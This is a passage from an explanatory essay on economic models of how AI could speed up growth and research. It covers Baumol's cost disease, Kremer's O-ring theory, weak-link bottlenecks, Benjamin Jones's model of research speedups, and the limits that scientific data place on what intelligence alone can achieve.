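Suppose κ is 1 and g is 0.69, which means doubling every year. If investors put 10 percent of GDP into the sector, it catches up in three years. If they put in 20 percent, it takes 2.2 years. In Binder's more detailed simulation, electricity generation doubles in about four years and doubles again in the next two.

Construction also takes time. Körding and Marinescu report that manufacturing projects worth over $100 million take 25.6 months on average. If all capital took that long to build, new machinery would have been paid for out of the much smaller output of two years earlier, so an economy that would otherwise double every year would double about every two years. Binder allows for these delays and still finds a doubling time well under two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* adds that automated firms would save on things that only human workers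 need, such as offices and driver's cabs. Construction delays alone therefore don't rule out very fast growth, although waiting for permits or a grid connection could slow it further.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the number of robots could double in a matter of months even if the earnings of existing robots paid for all the new ones. Outside investors, attracted by the high returns, could make growth faster still. The paper also mentions duckweed, a plant that can double its mass in under 48 hours. This shows that fast self-reproduction is physically possible, but it is little evidence of how soon anyone could build a factory that copies itself that quickly.

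Raw materials could also limit growth. Binder argues that they matter little because mining is only about 1 percent of output, but that share could rise sharply if firms had no substitutes. If firms still needed the same amounts, a tenfold rise in mining costs would bring mining to about 9 percent of spending, and a hundredfold rise would bring it to about half. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Manufacturers would use less of both, but gold is important in electronics. Binder expects cheap oil to run out first, and estimates that an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

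Kording and Marinescu suggest dividing the economy into a "human domain" and a "machine domain" instead if robots take over much physical work, and keeping the same equations. This works for their analysis of wages, but it gives up much of the original argument for a ceiling, because the machine domain would include steelworks and building sites as well as software. The fixed input would shrink from everything physical to the work that still needs people.

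Binder considers what would happen if people still had to do one task in 20. If everyone who used to do the other 19 could learn to do that one, output could grow about 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers. That is close to the 18-fold ceiling in Kording and Marinescu's baseline. But Binder expects AI to learn the remaining tasks before output grows that much, while Kording and Marinescu expect expensive robots and regulation to keep people doing some of the work.

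## Why can the slowest-improving tasks limit the whole economy?

Binder's economy can grow about 20-fold while people still do one task in 20. After that, the people's work limits output, however good the machines become. Economists have explained such limits in three ways. William Baumol's theory is about how people divide their spending between products that get cheaper and products that don't. Michael Kremer's is about mistakes, any one of which can ruin a product. Growth models with "weak links" treat the whole economy as a set of essential tasks. The theories are easy to confuse because in each one a slow or bad step holds back the rest, but they locate the limit on output differently and suggest different ways to raise it.

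### Baumol's cost disease

A string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes to perform as it did 200 years ago, yet the musicians earn far more. Baumol explained why in 1967 with a model of two sectors. Output per worker grows quickly in the "progressive" sector, roughly manufacturing, and slowly in the other, roughly services. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* describes the key assumption that wages in both sectors rise with productivity in the progressive one. An orchestra that didn't keep up with factory pay would eventually run out of musicians. Concerts therefore get more expensive relative to factory goods, even though musicians play as well as before.

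Suppose half of all workers make goods and half provide care, labor is the only input, and everyone earns the same wage. Output per worker grows by 6 percent a year (compounded continuously) in goods and not at all in care. If consumers' σ between goods and care is 0.5, the economy develops as follows.

| Year | Output per goods worker | Price of care relative to goods | Share of spending and workers in goods | Growth of total output |
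|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 3% a year |
| 23 | 4 | 4 | 33% | 2% a year |
| 77 | 100 | 100 | 9% | 0.5% a year |
| 154 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.06% a year |

Growth slows because it equals 6 percent times the share of spending on goods, which keeps shrinking. By the last row, people have about 200 times as many goods and twice as much care as at the start. But total output, calculated with the CES formula, has risen only 3.9-fold and can never rise more than 4-fold.

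The result depends on σ being below 1. If σ were 2, then as goods got cheaper, people would buy so many more of them that goods would make up 80 percent of spending after 23 years, and growth would speed up towards 6 percent.

Nordhaus tested the theory on American industries from 1948 to 2001 in *Baumol's Diseases*. Prices rose significantly faster in industries with slower productivity growth. These industries' real output fell relative to that of other industries, but their share of the economy rose. A σ between 0 and 1 would produce this pattern, because people would buy relatively less of what has become expensive but spend more on it. Outside manufacturing, industries with faster productivity growth tended to add hours and jobs more slowly. The shift towards slow-improving industries lowered overall productivity growth.

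Rising incomes could explain part of this, because richer people may want more health care and education at any price. Statisticians also find it hard to measure what a hospital or school produces, so some industries may look more stagnant than they are. Most of the prominent economists surveyed in Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* accept the basic pattern, but some think health care and education could become much more efficient than people usually assume.

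An industry that has improved slowly in the past could improve faster with AI. Teaching has improved slowly while each class has needed a teacher, but it might improve quickly if software could do much of the work. Baumol's theory explains what happens while a sector improves slowly, but it doesn't predict which sectors will remain slow.

### One bad step out of ten

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold. Millions of other parts worked, but that didn't help. The accident gave its name to Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, published in 1993, which models production as a series of tasks that must all succeed. If qᵢ is the chance that task i goes well, then

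expected output = value of a perfect product × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

If a product depends on ten tasks that each succeed 99 percent of the time, it works 0.99^10, or about 90 percent, of the time. If one task's success rate falls to 50 percent, the product works only about 46 percent of the time. Perfecting the other nine tasks would raise that to just 50 percent, while restoring the weak task to 99 percent would nearly double it.

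The factory can put more people on the bad task instead of finding a better worker if it can test each part before assembly. Seven attempts with a 50 percent success rate produce at least one good part 99 percent of the time. But if a flaw shows up only when the finished product fails, extra attempts at one step are useless, because nobody knows which part to pick. The factory would instead have to build almost twice as many complete products, and so pay for almost twice as much of the nine good workers' time. According to *O-Ring Theory*, an encyclopedia entry, Kremer's model assumes that several low-skill workers can't replace one high-skill worker.

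Because success rates multiply, it is also worthwhile to put good workers together. Suppose two products require two tasks each, and there are four workers, two who succeed 90 percent of the time and two who succeed 50 percent of the time. Pairing workers of equal skill gives 0.81 + 0.25, or 1.06 working products on average, while mixed pairs give 0.45 + 0.45, or 0.90. A better worker is worth more alongside other good workers, which is why wages in Kremer's model rise steeply with skill. By the same reasoning, a more reliable AI system is worth most to a firm that already does everything else well.

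Kremer's ceiling has a different origin from Baumol's. Kremer's model multiplies inputs together, which corresponds to σ = 1 in the CES formula, where output has no ceiling. Output in his model is limited only because a success rate can't exceed 100 percent. In Baumol's model, the ceiling remains even if the goods sector improves forever.

### Automating part of a job

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's multiplication to a single worker's job. The job's output is the product of the qualities of its n tasks. The worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks, and the quality of each task they do is proportional to the time they spend on it. A machine does a task at a fixed quality and takes none of the worker's time, so automating some tasks lets the worker do the others better.

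Suppose a job has ten tasks and the worker spends one hour on each, which gives a quality of 1 and an output of 1. If machines take over k tasks at quality θ, each remaining task gets 10/(10 − k) hours, and

output = θ^k × (10/(10 − k))^(10−k).

| Tasks automated | Hours per remaining task | Output if machines match the worker's old quality | Machine quality at which output stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
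| 1 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 12 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 39 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 0.77 |
| 10 | None left | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows that a machine can be much worse at a task than the worker was and still raise output, because the time it frees is so valuable. But the firm may have to automate several tasks at once to profit. If each machine costs 3 units of output, automating one task adds 1.6 units and costs 3, while automating six adds 38 and costs 18. A firm might therefore automate nothing for years while machines steadily improve, then automate half the job at once.

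The size of these gains is unreliable because the model lets quality rise without limit as the worker spends more time. With Kremer's success rates, the effect is much smaller. A worker who succeeds at each of ten tasks 90 percent of the time completes the whole job 35 percent of the time. If machines do six of the tasks equally well and the worker becomes perfect at the other four, the figure rises by about half, to 53 percent. This gain comes only from the errors that more time can prevent.

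Gans and Goldfarb conclude that a worker's income can rise when machines take over part of the job, and that popular indexes of how "exposed" jobs are to AI overstate how many people will lose their jobs. These indexes add up the tasks AI can do as if the tasks were independent. Radiologists are a common example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because they do much more than read scans.

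Higher output per worker creates more jobs only if customers buy enough extra, as in Tadepalli's example of tax returns. Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that the number of tasks in a job also matters. A firm that automates the only important task in a job saves the whole wage, so Imas worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants, although consultants score higher on AI exposure. A reader of the post concluded that consultants' value could keep rising until machines can do all but one or two of their tasks. Firms would then have a strong reason to automate the rest.

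Other models predict uneven returns to better AI too. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the gains depend on whether AI can do neighboring steps in a sequence, and they arrive only once AI is good enough to make longer sequences worthwhile. *Workflows and Automation* considers workers who learn how to do one task by doing another. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks adds little or nothing, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest, but automating the remaining tasks adds more.

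### Infinite software

Weak-link growth models extend Kremer's idea from one product to the whole economy. Charles Jones used them in 2011 to help explain why some countries are so much poorer than others, since unreliable electricity or transport can hold back every firm that needs it. These models combine tasks using the CES formula with σ below 1, so the outputs of the tasks don't have to be multiplied together and can grow without limit. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would still be finite, because the remaining task would determine it.

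Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that, even with AI, growth depends more on what is essential yet hard to improve than on what we already do well. As in Baumol's table, each task contributes to growth in proportion to its share of income, and when σ is below 1, the tasks that improve fastest earn a shrinking share. They also noted that growth could still explode if AI automated all production of both goods and ideas, since no slow task would then remain.

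Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) makes the same case for general readers. It appeared in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (Taylor 2026, *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*). Jones has since gone on leave from Stanford to join the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of Amodei's company (SIEPR, *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*). He was already presenting the argument at Stanford in February.

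Jones's best-known example, from his paper with Tonetti, is infinite software. Since software is about 2 percent of GDP, the ceiling formula at a σ of 0.5 gives 0.98^(−1), a gain of about 2 percent. Doubling the amount of software would produce about half of that gain. In a May 2026 talk, Jones gave the rule that infinite output of a task raises GDP by the task's share of GDP. The rule holds for small shares when σ is 0.5. Infinite software would raise GDP by only 0.9 percent if σ were 0.3, and by 6 percent if it were 0.75.

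Losing software lowers output much more than adding software raises it. If software fell to a tenth of its present level with σ at 0.5, output would fall by 15 percent. Jones warns, based on this asymmetry, that weak links delay the benefits of AI but make it easier to do great damage, since someone who uses AI to break one link, such as the financial system, harms everything that depends on it.

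Two features of the calculation make infinite software look less valuable than it might be. The 2 percent figure comes from the output of the publishing industry, the statistical category that includes software companies. A programmer who works for a bank counts as part of banking. The calculation also keeps the inputs to all other tasks fixed. In reality, the people and equipment that now produce software could do something else, just as workers in the Baumol example moved from factories into care. If everything moved and was equally productive in its new use, the ceiling would be

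highest possible output ÷ initial output = (1 − s)^(1/(σ−1)), for σ below 1.

For software at a σ of 0.5, this doubles the gain to about 4 percent, which is still small. The difference matters much more for larger groups of tasks. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, infinite productivity in cognitive tasks worth a third of GDP would raise output by 19 percent if the displaced workers stayed idle and by 78 percent if they all moved successfully to other work. The actual gain would be in between, since not every accountant would make a good nurse and the new nurses would need more equipment. Binder's 20-fold limit comes from the same formula with s at 0.95 and σ at 0.

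Jones also says that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. By the first formula, with σ at 0.3 and all links equally important, output would rise 2.2-fold. That is small compared with the improvement in the 17 links, but it equals about four decades of growth at 2 percent a year, the rate at which American incomes have grown for 150 years.

### A hundred million times the computing power

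Computers are the main historical evidence for weak links. Jones notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the early 1970s, yet nobody has become 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Computers' share of income rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, but has fallen to 3.0 percent since 2000. Jones and Tonetti read the fall as further evidence that σ is below 1.

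The fall in computers' share of income from 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent, taken alone, suggests that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, but only just. Suppose, for illustration, that computing has become a thousand times cheaper relative to everything else since 2000. If computers had kept doing the same tasks, a σ of 0.3 would have cut their share to about 0.04 percent. A fall to only 3.0 percent would require a σ of about 0.95. At that value, infinite software would raise GDP by nearly half, and infinite productivity in a third of the economy would raise it more than 2,000-fold.

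Jones and Tonetti can keep σ at 0.3 because machines in their model also spread to new tasks, which offsets the fall in capital's share that better machines cause. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes conditions under which this spread more than offsets the fall, so capital's share keeps growing even though the tasks are complements. A nearly stable share could therefore mean weak complements and little spread, or strong complements and a lot of spread, and researchers can't tell which from the data on computers' income.

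To measure the spread of automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks in each industry and judge how automated each one was in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In recent decades they have taken over nearly 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7 percent raises the productivity of labor by 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percent a year, because people can concentrate on fewer tasks. That accounts for all the growth in labor's productivity that Jones and Tonetti observe.

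They then calculate that if machines had improved just as fast since 1950 but never taken on a new task, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) would have been lost. The estimate relies heavily on ChatGPT's judgment. If tasks were really automated half as fast, the minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would drop from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and most of the result would disappear. Still, the calculation points to a large difference in growth between improving machines at their existing tasks and also giving them new ones.

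### Which tasks can AI enter?

That difference is also the basis of the best objection to the software example. Ordinary computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in advance, so they couldn't do most of the economy's tasks. Their income share measures how much we would gain from more of the tasks they already do, but it is a poor guide to the gain from tasks AI doesn't do yet, because nobody has paid AI for those. If cheap software learns to drive trucks, the gain comes from the income that now goes to truck drivers, not from software's 2 percent.

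Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes this point against Jones. It argues that AI became general enough for learning in one task to carry over to others only about a decade ago, too recently for the effect to show up in data that end between 2017 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti expect that people will still be doing tasks such as rewiring old buildings or running a kindergarten class for decades. Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth. On that view, σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor.

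The last step goes too far. Bayesian Investor accepts that energy may limit growth after 2030, and how tightly it did so would depend on σ between energy and everything else. But replacing a human bottleneck with a material one still matters, because people can build power stations much faster than they can raise and train more people. In Jones and Tonetti's own simulations, too, growth eventually explodes if machines take over every task. The two sides differ mainly over how soon machines will do the last human tasks.

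Early data on AI look more like the spread to new tasks than like the later history of computers. According to a study of the market for AI models in the same issue of Taylor's journal, the price of a given level of AI output has fallen about a thousandfold. If AI were only doing more of the same tasks, with a σ well below 1, its share of income should be collapsing. Instead, Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate that the value of AI capital rose about 40-fold between 2018 and 2024, while AI hardware became far cheaper for the same performance. Some of that investment is a bet on future income, and computers' share also rose during the dot-com boom before it fell. If AI's share of income fell while people still did much of the work, that would be a sign that AI had run into the weak links Jones describes.

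## How much could AI speed up research?

Weak links can hold back research, as they can the rest of the economy. Benjamin Jones's 2025 model describes a laboratory, company or whole field that tries to improve some outcome as fast as it can on a fixed budget, such as how long patients survive a certain cancer or how much electricity a solar cell produces. The work consists of many tasks, and each is done by either people or machines, whichever get more done per dollar. The marginal return to intelligence is how much faster the outcome improves, on the same budget, when the machines get better.

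### Three numbers for each field

The model's inputs are the share of research tasks that machines do, the productivity of machines at those tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. Machines include microscopes, centrifuges and telescopes as well as computers.

Jones mostly sets σ at 0.5 (θ = −1 in the paper's notation). The pace of research is then the harmonic mean of the pace of its tasks, which gives most weight to the slowest ones. Computer scientists know this rule as Amdahl's law. If one step takes half of a program's running time, making that step infinitely fast only doubles the program's speed, because the rest takes as long as before.

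Machine productivity is also an average weighted towards the tasks machines do worst. If machines became infinitely productive at half of their tasks and didn't improve at the rest, the average would rise only fourfold.

In Jones's main example, machines do half of all research tasks, and a third of research spending goes to them. These figures imply that having a machine do a task costs a quarter as much as having a person do it. The one-third figure comes from American and OECD statistics, in which labor accounts for around two-thirds of research spending.

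### Slightly better machines

If machines become 1 percent more productive, research speeds up by 1 percent times the machines' share of spending, or about 0.33 percent. The improvement is like paying 1 percent less for machine work, which saves a third of 1 percent of the whole budget and lets the laboratory buy about 0.33 percent more of everything.

The effect shrinks as machines improve, because better machines take up less of the budget. In the example, machines that are ten times as productive account for 14 percent of spending, so a further 1 percent improvement speeds up research by 0.14 percent. At a hundred times the original productivity, their share is below 5 percent.

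For a large improvement, let s be the machines' initial share of spending and m the factor by which their productivity rises. Then

new pace ÷ old pace = [1 − s · (1 − m^(σ−1))]^(1/(σ−1)).

With s at one third and σ at 0.5, research speeds up 1.7-fold if machines are ten times as productive, 2.04-fold if they are a hundred times as productive, and 2.25-fold if they are infinitely productive.

### Why 2.25 and not 1.5?

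The ceiling formula for fixed inputs, (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1)), gives only 1.5 for the same figures. The difference arises because the budget can move to the remaining tasks, as displaced workers did in the infinite-software example. Once machine tasks cost nothing, spending on human tasks can rise from two-thirds of the budget to all of it, which multiplies the ceiling by another 1.5, to 2.25.

When σ is 0.5, this works for every limit in the model. If the tasks that still limit research used to receive a fraction f of spending, research can speed up by a factor of 1/f with the same people on those tasks, and by another factor of 1/f when the whole budget moves to them.

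Some of the one-third pays for buildings, materials and particle accelerators, which AI could not replace. Jones therefore considers an AI that does only half of the machine tasks. The tasks it can't do received five-sixths of spending before AI, so even infinite intelligence would multiply the pace of research by only (6/5)², or 1.44. If AI does tasks that received 5 percent of spending, the limit is a factor of 1.11.

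### Taking over human tasks

AI can also take over tasks that people do now. If people keep a fraction h of their current tasks, the example becomes

new pace ÷ old pace = [(2 − h)/(3√m) + 2h/3]^(−2),

where m is again the improvement in machine productivity, now averaged over old and newly automated tasks alike.

| Current human tasks automated | Machines no better than now | 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely good |
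|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

The limit of 225 in the last column is 15 squared. If people keep a tenth of the tasks that used to receive two-thirds of spending, the remaining bottleneck is work that used to receive a fifteenth of spending. Even a thousandfold improvement in machines would give a factor of only 133.

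Automation also does little if the machines are no more productive than they are today. Giving them every task would then speed up research by a factor of 2.25, and only because they start out costing a quarter as much as people. If they cost as much as people for the same work, complete automation would not speed up research at all.

Jones calls AI transformative if it speeds up progress tenfold, roughly what the industrial revolution did to economic growth. Amodei's guess of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years is also about tenfold. In the example, no amount of intelligence produces a tenfold speedup until AI has taken over 53 percent of human research tasks, which Jones rounds to half. Machines have to become about a hundred times as productive to reach tenfold if 60 percent of tasks are automated, and about ten times as productive if 80 percent are.

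The millions of fast AI geniuses Amodei describes could achieve far less than he forecasts if most of what biologists do can't be done inside a computer. The threshold for this shortfall falls to about 30 percent of human tasks if σ is two-thirds, and rises to about 70 percent if σ is 0.3.

### Evidence from human teams

The main evidence for a σ of 0.5 comes from Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones's 2019 paper, *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*. They studied how the success of a team's work depends on its members, separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. According to Jones, σ was below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5. If one person's own work usually has an impact of 1 and another's has an impact of 9, a σ of 0.5 predicts that their joint work will have an impact of 1.8, much closer to 1 than to the average of 5.

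This is good evidence that a strong colleague can't fully make up for a weak one, but it's indirect evidence about AI. Ahmadpoor and Jones observed people rather than tasks, and Jones assumes that a machine's strengths and weaknesses combine as those of teammates do. Teams also aren't formed at random. If leading scientists save their best ideas for leading collaborators and give minor projects to students, mixed teams will do badly for reasons unrelated to σ. And the best scientist in a team is never a million times as productive as the worst, so the data don't cover gaps that large.

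Jones also suggests testing whether σ is low by looking for an important task that has improved enormously in a field that has not advanced much faster as a result. Computers have made economists' calculations vastly faster, yet economics doesn't seem to advance ten times as fast as before. Jones makes the same argument about telescopes, microscopes and AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) argues that bottlenecks keep even unlimited improvement in one task from producing unlimited progress.

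The test is weaker than it seems because it leaves out how much the field spent on the task beforehand. Suppose calculation took up 5 percent of economists' research spending and then became a million times as productive. The pace of research would rise by 11 percent if σ is 0.5 and would double if σ is 1. Neither increase would look like an explosion, and Jones admits it's hard to say how to measure progress in economics at all.

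Better estimates should be possible. Jones proposes listing all the tasks in a piece of research, measuring how well and at what cost people and AI do each one, and then varying the effort on different tasks to see how the result changes. Ordinary AI benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers, so a success on one question makes up for a failure on another. That works for an exam, but when designing a rocket, doing well on some tasks may not compensate for failing at one.

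A single σ may also be too simple, because one method of analyzing data can replace another but can't replace the data. Estimates of σ can change completely with the model. Using data on four leading AI companies, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that computing power and labor are strong substitutes under one set of assumptions but have a σ of about zero under another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lets the strength of each input's effect change as AI improves.

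### Can the money move?

Jones assumes that a laboratory can hire as many researchers as it likes at the going wage, which is reasonable for one laboratory. But if every laboratory gets the same AI at once, they all try to hire 50 percent more people for the tasks AI can't do, which raises wages instead of the number of researchers. With a fixed number of researchers, the limits in the last column of the table fall by a third, from 2.25, 4, 9 and 225 to 1.5, 2.7, 6 and 150.

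Jones defends the assumption by pointing out that research is only about 3 percent of the economy, so it could draw people from elsewhere. That seems right over ten or twenty years, but training a structural biologist takes most of a decade.

The model also assumes that researchers are equally good at every task, so if AI takes over statistics, the statisticians can run experiments instead. If the number of people on each remaining task stays the same, the factor of 150 falls to 15, and a tenfold speedup requires AI to take over 85 percent of human tasks rather than 53 percent. The model's largest speedups therefore depend at least as much on researchers being able to switch tasks as on how intelligent the AI is.

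Some bottlenecks don't respond to money at all. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, consider a three-year biomedical project with 24 months of thinking and writing and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are pure waiting, for instance for cells to grow. They estimate the new duration by dividing the time for each kind of work by its speedup and adding the waiting time:

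- If AI does the thinking 100 times as fast, the project takes 12.2 months and is about 3 times as fast.
- If robots also do the laboratory work 25 times as fast, it takes 3.6 months and is 10 times as fast.
- If everything except the waiting took no time, it would take 3 months and be 12 times as fast.

Thinking takes up two-thirds of the time in this project. If it also took two-thirds of the money, Jones's formula implies that infinitely fast thinking would speed the project up by at most a factor of 9, because the money saved would go into laboratory work. Hebenstreit and colleagues get a limit of 3 because they don't let anyone move into laboratory work. The actual limit is probably in between, since extra technicians could shorten nine of the laboratory months but not the other three. A field could also use its savings to run more projects at once, which would produce more results a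 year but wouldn't help much where each experiment has to wait for the result of the one before.

The speedups of 100 and 25 come from the best cases in the published literature, such as an AI system that wrote an encyclopedia-style article in 8 minutes. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers about these figures. Seven thought the figure for running experiments was too high, and seven thought the same about the figure for coming up with hypotheses. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to limit the speedup at least moderately. The sample is tiny, and the researchers were judging AI they had never used, but their doubts about hypotheses are interesting because most discussions treat ideas as the easy part for AI.

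### New tasks, and old ones that disappear

The model has a fixed list of research tasks, but new tools often create new work, a point Hall (2025) raises in a published comment on the paper. As Jones reports it, computers transformed important parts of particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the tasks that matter, partly because the new tools required new human work.

New tasks for humans could greatly reduce the speedup from AI. Suppose infinitely good AI does half of the tasks people did originally, for a ninefold speedup, but new human tasks appear that amount to a fifth of the original ones. The speedup is then only 4.6-fold. But physicists presumably take on the new tasks because they lead to better physics, so part of the apparent loss of speed would be a gain in the value of the results.

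In the model, the automation share and the productivity of machines are given, and nobody decides which tasks AI should learn next. In practice, AI companies and laboratories would look for the bottleneck and work on it, and they would gain more from removing a stronger one. Once machines are infinitely good at their current tasks, making them smarter at those tasks adds nothing, while automating another 1 percent of the remaining human tasks speeds up research by 2 percent.

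It's also odd to imagine an AI that is infinitely good at half of research but can't learn any other task. Jones mentions a version of the model that avoids this. In that version, a machine can do every task, though often very badly, and a laboratory starts using it when it gets more done per dollar than a person. A general improvement in AI then makes machines more productive and increases the number of tasks they do.

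Tadepalli builds such a link into the model of AI research, where each 1 percent rise in the level of AI technology shrinks the share of human-only tasks by a constant percentage. With the number of researchers fixed, the most research that unlimited AI labor could produce is

L ÷ (share of human-only tasks)^(1/(1−σ)),

where L is the number of researchers. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, so the ceiling rises about sixfold each time the human-only share halves. People never become entirely unnecessary in this model, yet no fixed ceiling remains either, because better AI keeps raising it.

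How much AI could speed up research depends on the field. An audience member at Jones's talk asked whether AI might help overcome bottlenecks in a way earlier technologies couldn't. Jones replied that everything is a bottleneck until you get good at it, and expected the largest effects in work done entirely on computers, such as designing algorithms. Drug discovery still requires laboratory work. Estimates of σ and the automation share for one of these fields are therefore a poor guide to the other.

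### A jump in speed, or lasting growth?

These multiples all describe the immediate jump in the pace of progress. Later progress depends on a separate parameter, φ, which measures how past advances affect future ones. Each advance makes further ones easier if φ is positive and harder if it's negative. For outcomes measured in percentage growth, such as income or the power of computer chips, a one-off jump in growth fades whenever φ is below 1. Jones thinks φ is usually below 1, given the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find.

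Suppose φ is −1 and productivity grows by 2 percent a year because research effort grows by 4 percent. AI then speeds up research 2.25-fold in a single, permanent step. Growth jumps to 4.5 percent but falls back to about 2.8 percent after 17 years and 2.3 percent after 35. In the long run, productivity is 50 percent higher than it would have been without AI and grows at the old rate.

Jones also argues that AI could matter enormously without being transformative. If it raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, people in 150 years would be about 50 times as well off as today, rather than about 15 times. That increase in growth matches the 1.44-fold speedup from infinite intelligence on half of the machine tasks. But with φ at −1, a single speedup of that size would eventually leave productivity only 20 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Keeping growth at 2.6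 percent for 150 years would take many such speedups, so AI would have to keep taking over new tasks.

### Bottlenecks within bottlenecks

Even a field that speeds up tenfold is only one part of the economy. Slow tasks hold back each field, and slow fields hold back the economy, which Jones calls the "double bottleneck." Similarly, someone who survives cancer because of a new drug can still die of heart disease, so a large gain in life expectancy needs progress against many diseases at once.

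The bottleneck between fields is Baumol's cost disease again, but it takes time to set in. Suppose a third of spending goes to products whose productivity growth rises from 2 to 20 percent a year, while growth in the rest rises to only 2.9 percent. Overall growth starts at 8.6 percent. If σ between the two groups is 0.5, the fast group's share of spending falls to about 8 percent after 20 years, and overall growth falls to 4.3 percent. After 40 years, overall growth is about 3.2 percent, close to the pace of the slow group. By then, people have had several decades of much faster growth than they are used to, and researchers have had that time to find out what holds back the slow fields.

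## Can greater intelligence replace new data in science?

Many fields advance slowly because researchers lack data. Amodei lists the need for data among the limits on intelligence, and in Jones's model, data collection is one of the tasks that can become a bottleneck. But the amount of new data needed to answer a question depends partly on the researcher's ability. A better scientist might notice an answer in work published years ago, or design one experiment that yields as much information as ten.

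A scientific question can be in any of four situations:

- Published findings already imply the answer, but nobody has put them together.
- Existing data contain the answer, but only a better analysis would extract it.
- Existing data are not enough, but a well-designed experiment could supply the rest cheaply.
- The answer depends on an observation that nobody has made and that has no cheap substitute.

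Intelligence can entirely replace new data when the answer is already published, but it cannot replace it at all when the decisive observation is missing. Much of the disagreement about AI and science is about how many important questions are close to each case.

### Answers already in print

In 1986 Don Swanson of the University of Chicago connected the findings of two groups of medical researchers who had not cited each other. One group had found that fish oil can make blood less viscous. The other had found abnormally viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's disease, which restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help these patients, and two years later researchers reported the first clinical trial in which it did.

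*Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) describes this case and six later ones. In one of them, eleven indirect connections suggested that a lack of magnesium contributes to migraine, and more than a dozen research groups later reported supporting evidence.

Such gaps exist because scientists specialize. A thousand specialties form about 500,000 pairs, and ten thousand form about 50 million, so for most pairs, nobody reads the literature of both specialties. Swanson and Smalheiser searched for links with a program that compared the words in article titles, and people then had to judge which links made sense. An AI system that has read the articles themselves should find many more links.

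Swanson and Smalheiser point out that a link found this way is only a suggestion. There was already some evidence that the drug indomethacin protects against Alzheimer's disease, but they found a chain of published findings which implied that it could make patients' thinking worse. Both could be true, and reading can't establish which effect is larger. Seven good examples also don't show how often such guesses are wrong.

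Amodei makes a similar argument about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that is now used to edit genes. He writes that biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes in general. He estimates that about one discovery of this importance happens each year, and that together they drive more than half of progress in biology. A few researchers make most of them, often more than once, which suggests to him that they depend on skill and not on luck or long experiments. Many are also independent of each other. He concludes that smarter scientists could make them at least ten times as fast.

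The answer was not available for the full 25 years. In 1987 biologists had seen only a strange repeated pattern in bacterial DNA. Around 2005, researchers matched the stretches between the repeats to the DNA of known viruses and proposed that the pattern was part of an immune system. Experiments confirmed this in 2007, and in 2012 biologists found out how the system cuts DNA. Matching the sequences was the kind of work Swanson had in mind, and a cleverer search might have done it sooner, but only once someone had sequenced enough viruses. The experiments would still have been necessary. So CRISPR supports Amodei's view that discoveries come later than they could, but thinking alone could probably have removed much less than 25 years of delay.

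### How much can a falling apple reveal?

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a much bolder claim about what analysis can achieve. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the stars begin to flicker, transmitting one bit a second. The bits form pictures, with a new one arriving every ten years. The people in the story have an average IQ of 140, and they work out the physics of an alien universe from a few pictures. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

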